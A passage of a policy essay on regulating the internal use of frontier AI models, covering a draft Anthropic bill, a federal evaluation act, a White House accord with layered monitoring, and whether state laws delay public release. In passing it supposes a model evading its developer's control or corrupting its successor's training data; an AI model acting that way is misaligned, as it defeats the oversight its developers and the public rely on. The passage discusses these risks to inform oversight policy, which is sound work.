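The power to block models that pose an unacceptable risk would cover training and commercial release as well as internal use. A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland accepts the likely disputes because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

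An earlier draft bill from Anthropic set a higher bar. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess companies periodically and report any such risk within 72 hours. Companies could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the results.

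The requirement that a risk be imminent is a serious limitation for internal research. If a model is corrupting its successor's training data, the danger may be months away, and by the time it is imminent the successor may already exist. Amodei's later wording would let the government act earlier but would also give officials more discretion.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, far more than either state can get through its summaries. But the bill defines deployment as providing access outside the developer's custody. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that its ban on deploying a model without complying would therefore have no effect on a model that never leaves the company.

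Federal legislation has mostly stalled, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. President Trump may still resist. A federal law could replace some state rules, as Anthropic's draft would. If it did so without covering internal use, companies might have fewer duties than they do now.

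#### Voluntary agreements

For now, the federal government relies mainly on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all.

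These controls begin during training, so they could catch problems in a model long before its release. But the auditors report to the company's own board, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the accord's message to companies as "police yourselves". The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding.

The government has also drawn up a voluntary framework for reviewing models, which it had not published by August. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the framework may include a 30-day review during which a company's own employees would have limited access to the model. This could act as a short waiting period, but only for companies that took part, and it would help much less if staff had already been using the model for months before the company submitted it.

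### Would stronger rules do more harm than good?

The existing state duties probably cost little compared with training a frontier model, and a company with revenue above $500 million can afford to write a few summaries. Requiring an assessment at the start of every training run could be more of a burden. The law would need to specify which of a company's many exploratory versions count as new frontier models, and the company would have to forecast what each new model will be able to do. That forecast is useful for deciding how well to protect the weights, but it can't replace an assessment of the finished model.

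SB 53 keeps internal-use assessments confidential on the grounds that disclosure could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold details of an unfixed weakness in a company's monitoring, but a weak reason to withhold everything. California could publish an anonymised overview of the internal-use summaries, as it must for incidents. However, there are so few large developers that readers might guess which company an entry described.

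In *Beware delaying public deployment*, Lifland lists the EU AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the rules that could delay public release and so widen the gap between internal and public models. Lifland suggests that these laws might do more harm than good, but is far from confident about this.

The two state laws probably cause little delay. A company can satisfy SB 53 by publishing its usual model card on launch day, and the long delays to Mythos-level models in 2026 came from Anthropic's own caution and a federal order. The EU's requirements are broader and could delay a launch there for longer. But Lifland is right that the incentives favor internal use, because releasing a model requires a public report and brings outside scrutiny, while keeping it internal requires only a confidential summary. Amodei's proposal would reduce this difference by requiring an assessment before internal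 use too.

Lifland has a similar worry that making companies legally liable for substantial harm might discourage them from releasing models but not from using them internally. Lifland assumed that internal use causes no direct harm, but the Hugging Face intrusion a few weeks later weakened that assumption. If a liability law covered accidents like this one, companies would have a financial reason to take more care with unreleased models too.
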